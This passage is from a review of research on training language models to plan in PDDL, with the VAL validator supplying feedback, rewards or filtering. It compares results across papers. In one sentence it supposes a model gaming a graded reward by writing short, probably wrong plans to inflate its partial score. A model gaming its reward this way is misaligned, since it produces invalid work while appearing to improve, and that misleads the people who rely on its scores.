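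### Pass-or-fail verdicts and detailed feedback

Belcamino and colleagues didn't test a simple pass-or-fail reward. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (Verma, La and colleagues, 2025) compared pass-or-fail feedback with more detailed feedback, but used both for further instruction rather than as rewards. The models were first trained on valid and invalid plans with explanations of each. They then wrote plans with the state after every action, and VAL checked each step. One version of the training told the model only whether an action was valid, while the other also included the precondition that failed or the effect that the model had applied wrongly. The table shows the success rates of Llama 3 8B on 100 problems per domain, with up to 15 rounds of feedback during training.

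| Domain | Before training | After explained examples only | With pass-or-fail feedback | With detailed feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28% | 78% | 89% | 94% |
| Obfuscated Blocksworld | 1% | 32% | 49% | 64% |
| Logistics | 11% | 23% | 72% | 79% |

VAL graded the test plans but gave the model no feedback, so the model produced the valid plans without help. Detailed feedback led to better results than pass-or-fail feedback in every domain. It also did so for GPT-4, by 7 to 15 points. The five-point difference in Blocksworld could be due to chance on its own, but a real advantage is likely because every comparison favored detailed feedback. Verma and colleagues also state that going from 10 to 15 rounds helped more when the feedback was detailed, but in their results the average gain was 4.5 points with detailed feedback and 5.5 with pass-or-fail.

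They conclude that the method improves planning across domains. Their evidence is that scores rose in all three of these domains, but a test on a domain left out of training would be stronger evidence.

A graded reward, unlike verbal feedback, needs safeguards against tricks that inflate partial scores. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), which uses VAL to train models for robot planning, therefore measures a plan's progress against a reference. Otherwise, a model could raise its score by writing shorter plans that are probably wrong.

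In *ProtoReasoning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead used VAL's verdicts to select training examples. Their model attempted each problem ten times, and they dropped the problems it always or never solved. This and further filtering reduced 34,123 planning problems to 2,424. One drawback is that the filter will discard many hard problems the model could sometimes solve. A problem it solves 5% of the time, for example, has a 60% chance of going unsolved in all ten attempts.

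The trained model's score on an internal planning test rose from 46.7% to 53.0%, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 82.7% to 86.7%. But the training also included 4,196 logic problems, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the planning training. He and colleagues report no separate results for PDDL domains left out of training.

*Training the Orchestrator* (2026) tested its model on domains left out of training, with much better results than Belcamino and colleagues. The model learns to choose which of 21 repair agents should work next on a PDDL description. After training on seven domains, its success rates in four others were within about five points of those in the training domains on problems like those in *PlanBench*, and within about eight on other classical domains. The biggest drops came with obfuscated names. The comparison with Belcamino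 and colleagues isn't quite fair, because this model only has to choose a suitable repair and a planner finds the plan. That may also be why it transfers better, since a missing fact looks much more alike across domains than the route to a goal does.

Training with a validator's verdicts can also make a model less useful in a loop that generates plans until the validator accepts one. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* warns that the success rates for one attempt and for many attempts can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem before training, and afterwards has an 80% chance on half of them and none on the rest. Its success rate in a single attempt rises from 10% to 40%. With 64 attempts per problem and a validator to check them, its success rate falls from 99.9% to 50%.
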